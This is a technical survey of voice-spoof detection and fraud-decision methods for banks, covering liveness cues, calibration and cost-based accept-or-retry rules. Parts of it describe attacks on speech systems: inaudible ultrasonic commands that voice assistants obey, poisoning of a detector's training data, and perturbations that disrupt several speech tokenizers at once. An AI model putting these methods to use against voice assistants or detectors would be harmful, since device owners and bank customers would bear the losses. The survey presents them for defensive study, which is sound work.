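When a customer says "pay", the "p" releases a puff of air. A microphone a few centimetres away picks it up as a short, low thump called pop noise. Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and capturing it again weakens the pops and makes them less consistent. *Pop Goes the Verifier* (Jamdar and Belman, 2026) describes VoicePop, a 2019 detector that uses this difference. It finds short bursts of low-frequency energy, measures their spectrum and passes the measurements to a simple classifier. Genuine speech can lack pops too, because a foam cover on a headset softens them and a traditional telephone line carries almost nothing below 300 Hz.

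Loudspeakers also change the balance of frequencies. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) sets out the usual model:

received sound = A × h × x

Here x is the speech, h is the filter of whatever emitted it (a mouth or a loudspeaker), and A is the effect of the air in between. If A is constant, any difference between live and replayed speech comes from h. Void, a 2020 detector, relies on this and compares how the power of live and replayed speech is spread over the spectrum. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) reports that Void had an error rate of 0.3% on one dataset and 11.6% on another. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* reports that single-microphone checks perform worse on recordings from complicated environments. A likely reason is that echo makes A vary with frequency, so the room's effect on the spectrum looks like the loudspeaker's.

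*SuperVoice* (2022) distinguishes live speech from playback by checking for energy above the range of human hearing. Live speech contains some energy there, but playback equipment usually samples at 48 kHz or less and so can't reproduce anything above 24 kHz. The method needs a microphone that samples above 48 kHz, and a second test of the low frequencies to detect attackers who have professional ultrasound equipment.

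A phone with two microphones can measure where each sound comes from. People form "f" at the lips and "k" further back in the mouth, so the difference in arrival time between the microphones shifts from one sound to the next. A loudspeaker emits every sound from the same place. If the path to one microphone grows by a centimetre, the sound arrives 29 millionths of a second later, which is 1.4 samples at 48 kHz but less than half a sample at 16 kHz. VoiceLive, the system in *A Continuous Liveness Detection System for Text-independent Speaker Verification* (2021), compares these shifts with a stored pattern and had an equal error rate as low as 1%. A closely related paper, *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices* (2021), reports that its subjects were few, young and educated, so older customers may get different results.

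*MagLive* (2024) uses the phone's magnetic sensor to detect loudspeakers, since most contain a magnet and a coil. The check takes 0.1 seconds on a Huawei phone. Piezoelectric loudspeakers, which move a ceramic disc, have no coil and might go undetected.

Most of these cues disappear on an ordinary phone call, which carries one channel of narrowband sound. A check for energy above 4 kHz gives the same reading there for live speech and a replay. The system should record the check as unavailable, because recording it as failed would turn away every customer on a landline.

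Injection also defeats the checks on received audio, because a file recorded close to the customer's mouth contains real pops and never passes through a loudspeaker. A check that runs on the phone, such as VoiceLive, helps only if the bank can trust the phone's software.

Attackers can also corrupt the detector's training data. Jamdar and Belman replaced 20% of it with synthetic speech that had artificial pops in the right places and a "genuine" label. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.7%, but that figure hides most of what happened, because about 90% of the test recordings were spoofs:

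| Detector | Spoofs caught | Genuine speech accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | 39.4% | 20.9% |
| Poisoned training data | 18.3% | 89.5% |

The clean detector was already useless because it rejected four out of five real speakers. Poisoning made it accept nearly everything. The same synthetic speech without the added pops lowered accuracy slightly more, to 23.6%, so mislabelled synthetic speech was enough to cause the drop. This is a good reason to verify where training recordings come from, but the experiment doesn't show how an accurate pop detector would respond to poisoning.

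### Ultrasound reflected from the lips

A phone can also emit sound and record its echo from the speaker's face. In *ULTRASOUND WATERMARK* by Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), the caller's phone emits six tones between 20 and 21.5 kHz. At 20 kHz the wavelength is about 17 mm, so when the lips move by 1 mm, the echo's path changes by 2 mm and its phase shifts by about 42 degrees. The phone can therefore detect movements much smaller than those needed to say a syllable.

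The call itself doesn't need to carry ultrasound. Software on the caller's phone combines the movement with the speech and generates a quiet watermark, which it adds to the audible voice. The phone at the other end checks that the watermark is present and fits the speech. During training, Hao and colleagues used a penalty that pulls matching speech and movement together and pushes mismatched pairs apart:

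penalty = (1 − similarity of matching pair) + max(0, similarity of mismatched pair − δ)

If the matching pair has a similarity of 0.9, the mismatched pair 0.5 and the margin δ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

They recorded 22 people on eight phones. The system passed 93% of genuine clips in clean conditions, and its results against replayed and synthetic voices depended on what the attacker did with his mouth:

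| Attack | AUROC | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 1.00 | 1% |
| Unrelated mouth movements | 1.00 | 0% |
| Movements matching a replayed voice | 0.84 | 37% |
| Movements matching a synthetic voice | 0.88 | 30% |

For the matching attacks, Hao and colleagues paired the fake voice with ultrasound from another person saying the same sentence. A thief who mouths along to a recording may succeed less often, but an acceptance rate of about one in three is too high for payments. Participants read only ten fixed sentences, so performance on unscripted speech is unknown.

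Live voice conversion is harder to detect because the impostor really is speaking, so his lips move with the words. Hao and colleagues argue that conversion delays the speech enough to put it out of sync with the movement. The fastest converter they timed took 36 milliseconds. They don't report how often the system accepted converted speech, and faster converters would weaken their argument.

Compression can remove the watermark from genuine calls. With the Opus codec at 96 kilobits a second, the system recognised 97% of watermarked speech. At 48 kilobits a second, it recognised only 8% and wrongly accepted half of the audio that had no watermark. AAC compression reduced recognition to 1%. A bank would have to control the apps at both ends of the call and the codec between them, and it still couldn't use the method for customers who call from a landline.

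### Commands that people can't hear

Ultrasound can also carry an attack. *DolphinAttack* (2017) describes voice commands that people can't hear but a voice assistant obeys. The attacker makes the loudness of an ultrasonic tone follow the waveform of a spoken command. Microphones don't respond in exact proportion to pressure, and their output contains a small part that depends on the square of the input. If m is the command, the varying loudness is 1 + m, and squaring it gives:

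(1 + m)² = 1 + 2m + m²

The term 2m is the command at its ordinary, audible frequencies. The system then filters out the ultrasound and passes the command to the recogniser as if someone had spoken it.

*DolphinAttack* (2017) tested 16 devices and seven recognition systems and succeeded on nearly all of them, from 2 to 175 cm away. Noise made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise but only 30% of the time in street noise. Later attacks worked from further away but used conspicuous equipment. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) cites ranges of 7.6 metres with 61 loudspeakers and 19.8 metres with 40 loudspeakers, amplifiers and external power. The devices tested in 2017 are old, so a manufacturer has to test current models before assuming they have the same weakness.

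One way to detect the attack is to look for the distortion that the m² term adds to the spoken command. But Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) point out in *EarArray* that a sophisticated attacker can remove such traces, so they compare how loud the sound is at several microphones instead. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of about 69 cm and bends easily around a smart speaker, so every microphone receives roughly the same energy. At 25 kHz the wavelength is 1.4 cm, and the device blocks some of the sound from reaching the microphones on its far side. Air also absorbs high frequencies faster. The differences in loudness remain after the microphones convert the command to audible frequencies, which shows that the sound travelled as ultrasound.

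EarArray identified inaudible commands with 99% accuracy and the attacker's direction with 98%. Phones and smart speakers didn't give outside developers each microphone's separate signal, so Zhang and colleagues built their own arrays of three and five microphones. In practice, the manufacturer has to add this check. Manufacturers could also block the ultrasound physically. *MetaGuardian* (2025) proposes a filter made of acoustic metamaterials, structures whose shape controls which frequencies pass, and notes that older designs needed more than 13 units to cover the whole range.

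A much simpler safeguard is to have the assistant ask for confirmation aloud. If it asks, "Shall I open the back door?", anyone in the room learns that it has received a command. This fails in an empty house, where the attacker can also send an inaudible "yes".

### Do the words make sense here?

A bank's voice agent can carry out a limited number of tasks, and it usually uses an intent classifier to match each request to one of them. Out-of-scope detection lets the classifier choose none of them. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) applies maximum softmax probability to this task, treating a request as out of scope if no known intent's probability reaches a threshold T.

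The operator sets the threshold T using only requests that the system should accept. To keep 95% of 1,000 such requests, the operator sorts their scores and puts T just above the 50th lowest. This fixes the share of in-scope requests that the system rejects, but the operator still doesn't know how many out-of-scope requests will get through.

To improve that second figure, Rashwan and colleagues train the classifier on artificial examples. They take the embeddings h₁ and h₂ of requests with different intents, mix them, and label the result out of scope:

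h = θh₁ + (1 − θ)h₂, with θ chosen at random between 0 and 1

They also add unrelated questions from a public collection. They report gains over recent methods of 6–15% in macro-F1 on known intents and 8–20% on out-of-scope ones. All the tests used text, so the results don't account for speech recognition errors. The mixing could also lead the classifier to reject valid requests from real customers. "I've lost my card and need a new one" combines two valid intents, and its embedding may lie close to the mixtures the classifier has learned to reject.

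A command grammar lists every sentence that the system can accept, such as "pay", then one of 20 saved payees, then a whole number of pounds up to 200. That allows 4,000 sentences, none of which sends all the customer's savings to a new account. But a recogniser that has to choose from the list will match any other speech to one of these sentences. If the customer says "don't pay Anna fifteen pounds", the closest permitted sentence is "pay Anna fifteen pounds". The grammar therefore needs a "none of these" option and should include common negations.

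Known facts can narrow the choice further. In air traffic control, pilots identify themselves by callsign, and the radar display shows the callsigns of aircraft in the area. Suppose the sound of a message fits "247" better than "257", with likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.3. The display shows ten aircraft, including 257 but not 247. If 99% of messages come from aircraft on the display, each of the ten has a prior probability of about 0.099. If the other 1% is spread over 1,000 possible callsigns, 247 has a prior probability of 0.00001.

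- 257: 0.3 × 0.099 = 0.0297
- 247: 0.5 × 0.00001 = 0.000005

Given the radar data, 257 is nearly 6,000 times as likely as 247, although the recogniser scored 247 higher. If both aircraft are on the display, the list hardly helps and the controller has to ask which one called. An aircraft with a failed transponder may have no callsign on the display, so a system without a "none of these" option would attribute its message to another aircraft. A hoaxer with a radio can use any callsign he has overheard, so a match makes the words more credible but isn't evidence of who said them.

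Pilots also read instructions back. If the controller says "descend to 8,000 feet" and the pilot answers "6,000", one of them has made a mistake that the controller can correct. Speech recognition software can compare the two, but its errors may outnumber the pilots'. If pilots misstated the altitude in 0.5% of read-backs and the recogniser got it wrong in 3%, about six out of seven alarms would be the recogniser's fault, and the controller might start to ignore the alarms.

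A bank can check that "Anna" is a saved payee and that the account holds enough money. These checks can't distinguish "fifteen" from "fifty" when the account covers either amount, so the bank still needs to read the amount back. The bank also can't match a payee who isn't on file, and a thief is likely to name one.

### What a smart-home benchmark found

*Reject or Not?* (Men, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models decide which household requests to ignore. Its benchmark contains 11,913 Chinese requests from appliance users' logs, each with text and speech. A system should accept 11,318 of them and reject the other 595, which include garbled transcripts, conversations between people in the room, and 232 unreasonable commands such as setting an air conditioner to 40 °C.

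The older methods that Men and colleagues describe have gaps. A keyword list can mistake "give me the remote control", said to a relative, for a command. A grammar check rejects "turn on" because it has no object but accepts "turn on the lamp that doesn't exist". Catching the reference to a missing lamp requires a list of the household's devices.

Their own method starts with a small language model trained on accepted and rejected requests. It adds the household's recent dialogue and the three most similar requests from a store of those the system had wrongly rejected. Its accuracy on the text was 96.75%, but a system that accepted everything would score 95%. Weighted by type, the method rejected only about half of the requests it should have, and 42% of the unreasonable commands. It wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of valid requests.

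Some models took the audio directly. Their results depended heavily on whether the instructions were generic or written for the task:

| Model and instructions | Ordinary commands accepted | Unreasonable commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, generic | 44% | 86% |
| Qwen3-Omni, tailored | 91% | 21% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, generic | 82% | 43% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, tailored | 99.99% | 3% |

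The tailored instructions mostly made the models accept more inputs of every kind, as lowering the threshold would. An operator who looked only at ordinary commands would think the second model had become nearly perfect.

The speech results are also weak evidence about real homes, because Men and colleagues generated all the audio from the text to protect users' privacy. Synthetic clips don't reproduce the effects of distance, echo or a turned head, which would help a model notice that someone is talking to a relative. Under the benchmark's own rules, a system should reject even very lifelike synthetic speech, so a model that followed them strictly would reject every clip.

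### Does the situation fit?

A request can sound live and make sense but still come from the wrong person. One sign is a change of speaker during the call. The system can compute a speaker embedding every few seconds and compare it with the embedding from the start of the call. A sudden drop in similarity may mean a thief took over after the customer passed the identity check, but it may also mean the customer's son is helping her or she switched to speakerphone.

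A fake voice may last for less time than such a check can measure. Hao and colleagues replaced part of each two-second clip with synthetic speech and left the genuine ultrasound in place. When half the speech was synthetic, three audio-only detectors accepted 91% to 100% of the clips, and the ultrasound system accepted 26%. When only 0.2 seconds was synthetic, which may be long enough to replace the last syllable of "fifteen", the audio-only detectors accepted every clip and the ultrasound system accepted 30%.

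The phone's history is often more informative than the voice. Suppose 60% of fraudulent calls and 2% of genuine ones come from a phone that the bank hasn't seen before. An unknown phone is 30 times as likely in a fraudulent call as in a genuine one. But if only 100 of 100,000 calls are fraudulent, 60 fraudulent calls and 1,998 genuine ones come from unknown phones, so about 97% of the calls from unknown phones are genuine. An unknown phone is therefore enough reason to make another check, but not to refuse the caller.

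When a call comes from an unknown phone, the caller's location adds less evidence than it seems to, because the two signals overlap. For example, a customer whose phone is stolen on holiday calls from both a new phone and a new country. If half of the honest callers with unknown phones are abroad, and so are half of the dishonest ones, then being abroad provides no further evidence about those callers. A system that treats the two signals as independent will overestimate the risk.

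The displayed phone number is weak evidence because callers can fake it. Some networks sign calls under the STIR/SHAKEN framework. Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) explain in *CALLSHIELD* that the signature records how confident the phone company is in the caller's right to use the number, but doesn't identify the person calling. The signature works only on internet-based networks and is often lost when a call passes through older equipment. They also cite figures that 25% of calls with the middle confidence rating and 33% of those with the lowest are robocalls.

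For a risky payment, the bank can show the amount and payee in its app and wait for the customer to approve them. Asking only "Are you on the phone to us?" isn't enough, because the customer might be on the phone while malicious software changes the payment. The confirmation request may still reach the attacker if the app runs on a compromised phone or someone recently changed the number on file.

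Real emergencies fail many of these checks at once. A customer in a foreign hospital may call her bank at three in the morning from a stranger's phone, with a hoarse voice, and ask for a large transfer. An impostor could tell the same story, so a plausibility score can't separate them. The bank can block her card immediately, since that does little harm if the caller is lying, and insist on contact through a known channel before it sends money. It also has to plan for customers who have lost the phone that channel depends on.

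### A secret key carried in the voice

The bank and the customer can avoid judging plausibility if their devices share a secret. CallShield, the system that Rabhi and colleagues built, authenticates a caller through the sound of an ordinary call. The two sides agree on a key beforehand, for example when the customer registers. During the call, their software adds inaudible data to the speech in four steps:

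1. The caller's device sends a start signal.
2. The other device replies with a challenge of 128 bits, half of them random and half identifying the session. This is an exchange between machines, unlike the spoken tasks that a system can set to expose a cloned voice.
3. The caller's device combines the challenge with the key and returns a 128-bit code.
4. The other device calculates the same code and, if they match, sends a confirmation.

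Someone who clones the voice or fakes the number can't produce the code without the key, and a recording of an earlier call contains the answer to a different challenge.

The system is slow because it hides only one bit in each 40-millisecond slice, or 25 bits a second. At the default strength, about 8% of the bits arrive wrong. Rabhi and colleagues therefore expand each 128-bit message to 511 bits, which lets the receiver correct up to 55 errors, more than the 41 or so expected. The challenge and the response take about 20 seconds each, and a full exchange averages 63 seconds. The bank would therefore have to start the exchange early in the call and keep both sides talking.

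On clean telephone speech, 86% of exchanges succeeded at the first attempt and 99.2% after retries with a stronger watermark. With distortion, at least 95% still succeeded after retries, and Rabhi and colleagues report no false acceptances of attackers without the key. But they simulated the phone line with noise, echo, filtering, delays and volume changes, and the reported tests don't include a mobile codec. Given what compression did to the watermark from lip movements, a bank should run trials on real mobile calls before relying on these figures.

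A correct code proves only that a device with the key took part in the call, so a thief who has unlocked the customer's phone could pass. Because the code isn't calculated from her words, malicious software on the phone could also change "fifteen" to "fifty" without disrupting the exchange. The bank still needs to verify the caller's identity and confirm the payment.

### AI callers acting for real customers

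Some callers with synthetic voices have a legitimate reason to call. A customer may have an AI assistant call to dispute a bill, or may use a speech-generating device because she can't speak. A countermeasure may correctly label these voices synthetic, but a bank that treats the label as proof of fraud will turn away its own customers.

Biometric Update's *The agentic caller always rings at scale* reports a warning from Gabe Regan, an executive at Reality Defender, which sells voice-fake detection. He says AI callers can pass the phone company's checks, move through menus at normal speed and answer security questions correctly, so their behaviour looks normal where an older robocall's would expose it. He also recognises that blocking all AI callers would deny service to real customers.

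Regan cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that AI will resolve 80% of common customer service issues by 2029 without human help. That forecast is about answering requests, not about how many of a bank's incoming calls will come from AI. The article gives no measurement of that share, and the company has an interest in making the problem look large. A bank can count such calls by asking callers whether they are using an assistant and comparing the answers with its countermeasure's scores.

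When an AI assistant calls, the bank has to establish who authorised the call and what the assistant may do. The customer could register the assistant in the bank's app, allow it to ask about bills but not to add payees, and withdraw the permission at any time. The assistant could then prove its identity with its own key. A key exchange like CallShield's might work, since it doesn't depend on whose voice carries the data, although Rabhi and colleagues tested it only on human speech. Customers who use a speech-generating device need a different arrangement, because they are making the call themselves and should have the same powers as any other customer. With their agreement, the bank can note the device on their account and verify them through the app instead of by voice.

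## Deciding whether to accept, ask again or refuse

A single call can produce a signal-to-noise ratio, a countermeasure score and a note that the phone is unknown. To act on them, the operator has to estimate the probability that the capture is a spoof, then use it to work out the expected loss from accepting, asking again or refusing. Even an excellent detector can lead to bad decisions if the operator misinterprets its scores.

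### Calibrating the score

Team T45 had the best detector in the open condition of ASVspoof 5, where teams could use pretrained models. But the detector's scores ran from 0 to 1, and the organisers had fixed the threshold in advance at −0.64, so it accepted every capture, including the spoofs.

The threshold follows from the assumptions of Wang and colleagues that 5% of captures are spoofs and that a false acceptance costs ten times as much as a false rejection. These give β, the weight on false rejections in the contest's detection cost:

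β = (1 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.05) = 1.90

Accepting a capture has the lower expected loss when its likelihood ratio multiplied by β is greater than 1. Equivalently, the log-likelihood ratio has to be above the Bayes threshold of −log β, which is about −0.64 for β = 1.90. The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions. If only 1% of captures were spoofs, β would be 9.9 and the threshold would be −2.29.

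Using T45's raw scores, the system could accept some captures and reject others only if the threshold was between 0 and 1. Under the contest's error penalties, the threshold falls in that range when spoofs make up between about 9% and 21% of captures. With a lower share of spoofs, the system would accept everything, and with a higher share it would reject everything.

The repair took one line. The scores looked like probabilities, so Wang and colleagues converted each score y to log-odds:

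log(y / (1 − y))

A score of 0.9 becomes 2.20 and a score of 0.3 becomes −0.85, which is now below the threshold. T45's decisions improved greatly, although the detector hadn't changed.

A detector's log-odds equal a log-likelihood ratio only if it was trained on equal numbers of genuine and fake recordings, or if its developers corrected for the imbalance. The contest's training set has 8.7 fake recordings for every genuine one. Without correction, a detector trained on it would produce log-odds about 2.16 lower than the log-likelihood ratio, which is enough to reject many genuine callers.

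A more general repair fits a straight line to the scores:

log-likelihood ratio = a × score + b

Logistic regression finds *a* and *b* from labelled recordings. Team T27 used it in the contest, and its decisions were good over a wide range of thresholds. *WeDefense* (Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues, 2026) includes the method in a free toolkit for detecting fake audio and notes that calibration has had little attention in this field. Calibration doesn't change the equal error rate as long as *a* is positive, so a developer who reports only that rate has no incentive to calibrate.

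A buyer can ask for a measure that does register calibration, the cost of log-likelihood ratios:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) over bona fide captures + average of log₂(1 + eˢ) over spoofs]

Here s is the score read as a log-likelihood ratio. A genuine capture that scores 3 adds a penalty of 0.07, and one that scores −3 adds 4.4, so confident errors raise Cllr sharply. A detector that always outputs zero has a Cllr of 1. A detector that separated the two classes perfectly, giving every genuine capture a 1 and every spoof a 0, would still have a Cllr of 0.73, because a log-likelihood ratio of 1 is only weak evidence that a capture is genuine and a ratio of 0 is no evidence either way. T27 achieved 0.2, while some other leading systems were close to 1.

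A threshold calibrated on one set of recordings may fail on another. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026) sets a threshold for each of 11 public detectors on existing benchmarks, then applies it to spoofs in 66 languages. This is much closer to what an operator does than choosing the best threshold after seeing the results. But the collection contains no genuine speech, so a detector that rejected every recording would get a perfect result. An operator serving callers in a new language also has to collect genuine calls in that language to measure false rejections.

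### What a flag means when spoofs are rare

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls, of which 1% are spoofed, and its countermeasure has a 5% error rate in both directions.

| | Spoofed calls | Genuine calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 flagged calls, 495 (84%) are genuine. The flag is strong evidence, raising the probability of a spoof from 1% to 16%, but a bank that refused every flagged call would turn away about five genuine customers for each impostor it stopped. Among the calls the detector didn't flag, the probability of a spoof is 0.05%.

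These percentages depend heavily on the assumed share of calls that are spoofs, which few operators know well. If the share is 0.1%, only 1.9% of flagged calls are spoofs, compared with half if the share is 5%. An operator who takes the share from a vendor's brochure may therefore get badly wrong probabilities even from a well-calibrated detector.

### Costing the three responses

To choose between accepting, asking again and refusing, the bank needs a cost for each outcome. The following figures are invented: an accepted spoof costs 1,000, a rejected genuine caller costs 20, and a second capture costs 1 in time and annoyance. If the bank asks again, it follows the result of the second check, which also errs 5% of the time, independently of the first. With p as the probability of a spoof, the expected costs are:

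- accept: 1,000p
- refuse: 20 × (1 − p)
- ask again: 1 + 0.05 × 1,000p + 0.05 × 20 × (1 − p) = 2 + 49p

Asking again has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.2% and about 26%. Its expected loss equals that of accepting at the lower value, where 1,000p = 2 + 49p, and that of refusing at the upper value, where 2 + 49p = 20 − 20p.

| Call | Probability of a spoof | Accept | Ask again | Refuse |
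|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 0.05% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Flagged | 16% | 161 | 9.9 | 16.8 |

The bank should accept the calls the detector didn't flag and ask again on the ones it did. If the bank couldn't ask again, it would refuse any call with a probability above 2%.

Whether to accept a call or check again depends on the request as well as the voice. If accepting a spoofed transfer request would cost 100,000, accepting even an unflagged call has an expected cost of 53, compared with 4.7 for checking again. An impostor gains nothing by asking for a branch's opening hours, so the bank can answer that question without checking again, even if the call is flagged.

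The result depends most on the assumption that the two checks are independent. Suppose the second check only repeats the result of the first, as it might for the man with the cold. A flagged caller is then certain to fail again, so asking again costs 1 + 20 × (1 − p), one more than refusing at once. For an unflagged caller, asking again costs 1 + 1,000p, one more than accepting. There is then no value of p for which asking again has the lowest cost.

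Real repeat captures fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. For the flagged call in the table, asking again stops being worthwhile if more than about 46% of wrongly flagged customers fail the second time, or if more than about 9% of flagged spoofs pass the second time, for instance because the impostor switched to better software. Before building a retry into its procedure, the bank should measure both rates on callers who have already failed once, because the 5% error rate from a general test doesn't measure how those callers do on a second attempt.

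Other responses can be compared in the same way. Suppose asking for approval in the bank's app adds a loss of 4 from delay and effort, stops all but 0.5% of spoofs, and fails for 5% of genuine customers, perhaps because they have no signal. Its expected loss is 5 + 4p, which makes it better than asking again when p is above about 7%, and better than refusing when p is below about 63%. For the flagged call, the expected loss is 5.6, compared with 9.9 for another capture, so on these figures the bank should use the app instead of capturing again.

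### Chow's reject option

The idea of letting a machine withhold its answer dates back to Chow (1957), who assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings when designing systems to read printed characters. Chow used *reject* to mean declining to decide, so a rejected capture in this sense is one the bank asks about rather than refuses.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for when to withhold a decision between two classes. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for withholding, the system should withhold whenever the probability of either class is between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, that means between 20% and 80%.

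The bank's rule has the same form as Chow's, but it penalises the two kinds of error differently. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to withholding a decision, which leaves out any mistakes made afterwards. If the bank used a fixed penalty of 1, it would ask again whenever the probability of a spoof was between 0.1% and 95%. Including the errors of the second check lowers the upper limit to 26%. A fixed penalty is suitable for referring the case to someone who will almost certainly get the answer right, but it greatly overstates the benefit of a second capture that could also lead to a mistake.

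As the 2020 paper points out, the system only has to determine which side of a limit a probability is on. The bank doesn't need to distinguish a 40% chance of spoofing from a 70% chance, since it refuses the call either way. It does need to distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%, which is hard because even 10,000 labelled calls at those rates would contain only about 10 or 30 spoofs.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits how often the system may withhold a decision, so it needs neither probabilities nor error costs. A bank might prefer this if its managers can agree to inconvenience no more than 3% of callers but can't agree on what an annoyed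 customer costs, although choosing 3% over 6% still implies a view of that cost.

Some audio systems set their confidence threshold without considering the consequences of errors. *Towards Reliable Audio Deepfake Attribution and Model Recognition* (Di Pierno, Allegra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that identifies which technology made a fake. It labels a recording "unknown" if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold taken from its confidence on the training data. That is reasonable for an investigator sorting recordings, but a bank using this method would apply the same threshold to a question about opening hours and a transfer of someone's savings.

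### Wald's sequential test

Chow's rule decides whether to withhold an answer from the evidence already at hand. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, dealt with the case where more evidence can keep arriving. *DKVE* (2026), a paper on checking encryption keys in messaging apps, sets out the procedure. After each observation, the tester adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running total and stops when the total crosses one of two limits:

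- upper limit: log((1 − β) / α)
- lower limit: log(β / (1 − α))

In a voice check where positive values are evidence of bona fide speech, α is the tolerated rate of accepting spoofs and β is the tolerated rate of rejecting genuine callers. This β is not the weight in the detection cost. The system accepts if the value is above the upper limit, refuses if it is below the lower limit, and captures again if it is between the two.

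If the bank tolerates a 1% rate for each type of error, the system accepts when the total reaches 4.6 and refuses when it reaches −4.6. With a check that errs 5% of the time, a pass is 19 times as likely from a genuine caller as from a spoof, so it adds log 19, or 2.94, to the total. A flag subtracts the same amount. One result is therefore not enough to reach either limit. Two passes bring the total to 5.9 and the system accepts, two flags bring it to −5.9 and the system refuses, and one of each returns it to zero.

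A caller gives 2.2 captures on average, and about 0.3% of decisions are wrong. Recording everyone three times and taking the majority would be slower and get 0.7% wrong. Wald and Wolfowitz proved more generally that, among tests with the same error rates, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average.

But Wald's limits don't depend on how rare spoofs are, so this procedure would make all 9,900 genuine callers in the example speak at least twice. The bank can correct that by starting the total at the prior log-odds and setting its limits from the costs. The prior log-odds are also 4.6 when 99% of calls are genuine, and the band from 26% to 0.2% runs from 1.0 to 6.2 in log-odds. A pass on the first capture raises the total to 7.5, so the bank accepts the caller. A flag lowers it to 1.7, which is inside the band, so the bank asks again.

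Wald's test also has no limit on the number of observations, and the proof assumes that these are independent and come from a source that doesn't react. An impostor who learns from each failure does react, and repeated captures aren't independent if a customer is hoarse all day. For voice checks, the operator should set a maximum number of captures and decide beforehand what to do if the evidence is still unclear after the last one.

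### Combining several checks

Operators tend to add checks over time, and the false rejections add up too. If each of four independent checks wrongly flags 3% of honest calls, and the system acts on any flag, the share of honest calls affected is:

1 − 0.97⁴ = 11.5%

That is about 1,136 of the 9,900 genuine calls. To bring the total back to 3%, the operator would have to set each check to flag only 0.76% of genuine calls, and each would then miss more attacks. Requiring two flags instead would reduce the total to 0.5%, but it would miss the many attacks that trigger only one check. A replayed recording of the customer, for example, may trigger only the loudspeaker test.

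Adding log-likelihood ratios works better than counting flags, because strong evidence then counts for more than weak evidence. In the earlier example, the bank sees an unknown phone in 60% of fraudulent calls and 2% of genuine ones. At those rates, about 67 of the 590 flagged calls come from unknown phones, and 57 of them are spoofs, so the probability of a spoof rises from 16% to 85%. For the 523 or so calls from known phones, it falls to 7%. On the costs above, the bank would refuse to act by voice for the first group and make another check on the second. Checking the phone gives the bank more information than a second capture might, without asking the caller to repeat anything.

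Adding the risk scores from separate checks overstates the risk when the checks overlap, as they do for an unknown phone and a foreign location. Noise on a bad line can lower the countermeasure's score, the recogniser's confidence and the speaker match at once, and adding the three resulting risks could make an honest caller look certain to be a fraud.

Logistic regression can allow for this overlap. As the *WeDefense* toolkit does, it extends the calibration formula to several scores:

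log-likelihood ratio = a₁ × score₁ + a₂ × score₂ + … + b

If two detectors mostly agree, fitting tends to split the weight between them. The combined score is already calibrated, at least for data like the recordings used to fit the weights. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) applies the same principle to detectors that each specialise in one kind of trace, so an operator can see which trace contributed most to the result. More detectors don't guarantee a better answer, since a single stronger detector beat the trained combination in *From Scores to Evidence*.

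Fitting to ordinary calls cannot account for an attacker who targets several models at once. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) looked for changes to audio that disturbed four speech tokenizers at once, the components that turn sound into the representations speech models use. They found that the four shared sensitive directions. Over 30 samples, a change along one shared direction produced a word error rate of 155% on a recogniser built on one of the tokenizers, while the part of the attack outside that direction produced 26%. In a separate test, random noise with the same energy as the full attack produced about 10%. Two recognisers that rarely fail together on a noisy street may therefore fail together under attack, so their agreement is less reliable than ordinary test data suggest.

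Speaker verification adds another kind of error. *t-DCF* (2018) describes a countermeasure and a verification system working in sequence, with separate penalties for each system's mistakes. If the countermeasure rejects 5% of genuine callers and verification rejects 3% of the rest, the two together reject 7.9%. If 5% of cloned voices pass the countermeasure and verification matches 80% of those to the customer, 4% get through both. A thief using his own voice passes the countermeasure 95% of the time, but if verification accepts 2% of strangers, he gets through both only 1.9% of the time.

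A bank that considers some of these errors worse than others can adjust the probabilities to reflect that. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) multiplies the prior probability of each kind of attempt by a weight for how bad the matching error is, then rescales the results to add up to 1. To score the contest's second track, the organisers assumed that in real use 94.05% of attempts would come from the right person, 0.95% from other people and 5% from spoofs, and that accepting either kind of impostor would be ten times as bad as rejecting the right person. The rescaled figures are 61%, 6% and 33%. A system that uses these as its priors can treat every error as equally bad.

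### Choosing a response by cause

A probability shows how worried the bank should be about a call but not what would resolve the doubt, so two calls that both score 16% can need opposite treatment. Asking again is more useful when the next capture is likely to differ from the last, so the system should report the suspected cause along with the score.

| Suspected cause | Typical signs | Response | Is a second capture useful? |
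|---|---|---|---|
| Passing noise, clipping or lost packets | A signal check fails | Name the fault and ask again | Yes |
| Two similar words | "Fifteen" and "fifty" both score well | Ask which one the customer meant | Yes, for that word only |
| Hoarseness, impairment or unfamiliar accent | The customer's past calls were flagged too, or she mentions a cold | Use the app or a person | Rarely |
| Neural codec or noise suppression | False rejections cluster on one app or handset | Turn off suppression or change channel | Only after the change |
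| Replayed or cloned voice | Low countermeasure score on clean audio | Set a challenge, confirm in the app, or refuse | Only if the task is new |
| Crafted sound in the room | Transcript changes when the system disturbs the audio | Ask the customer to stop any playback, then ask again | Often |
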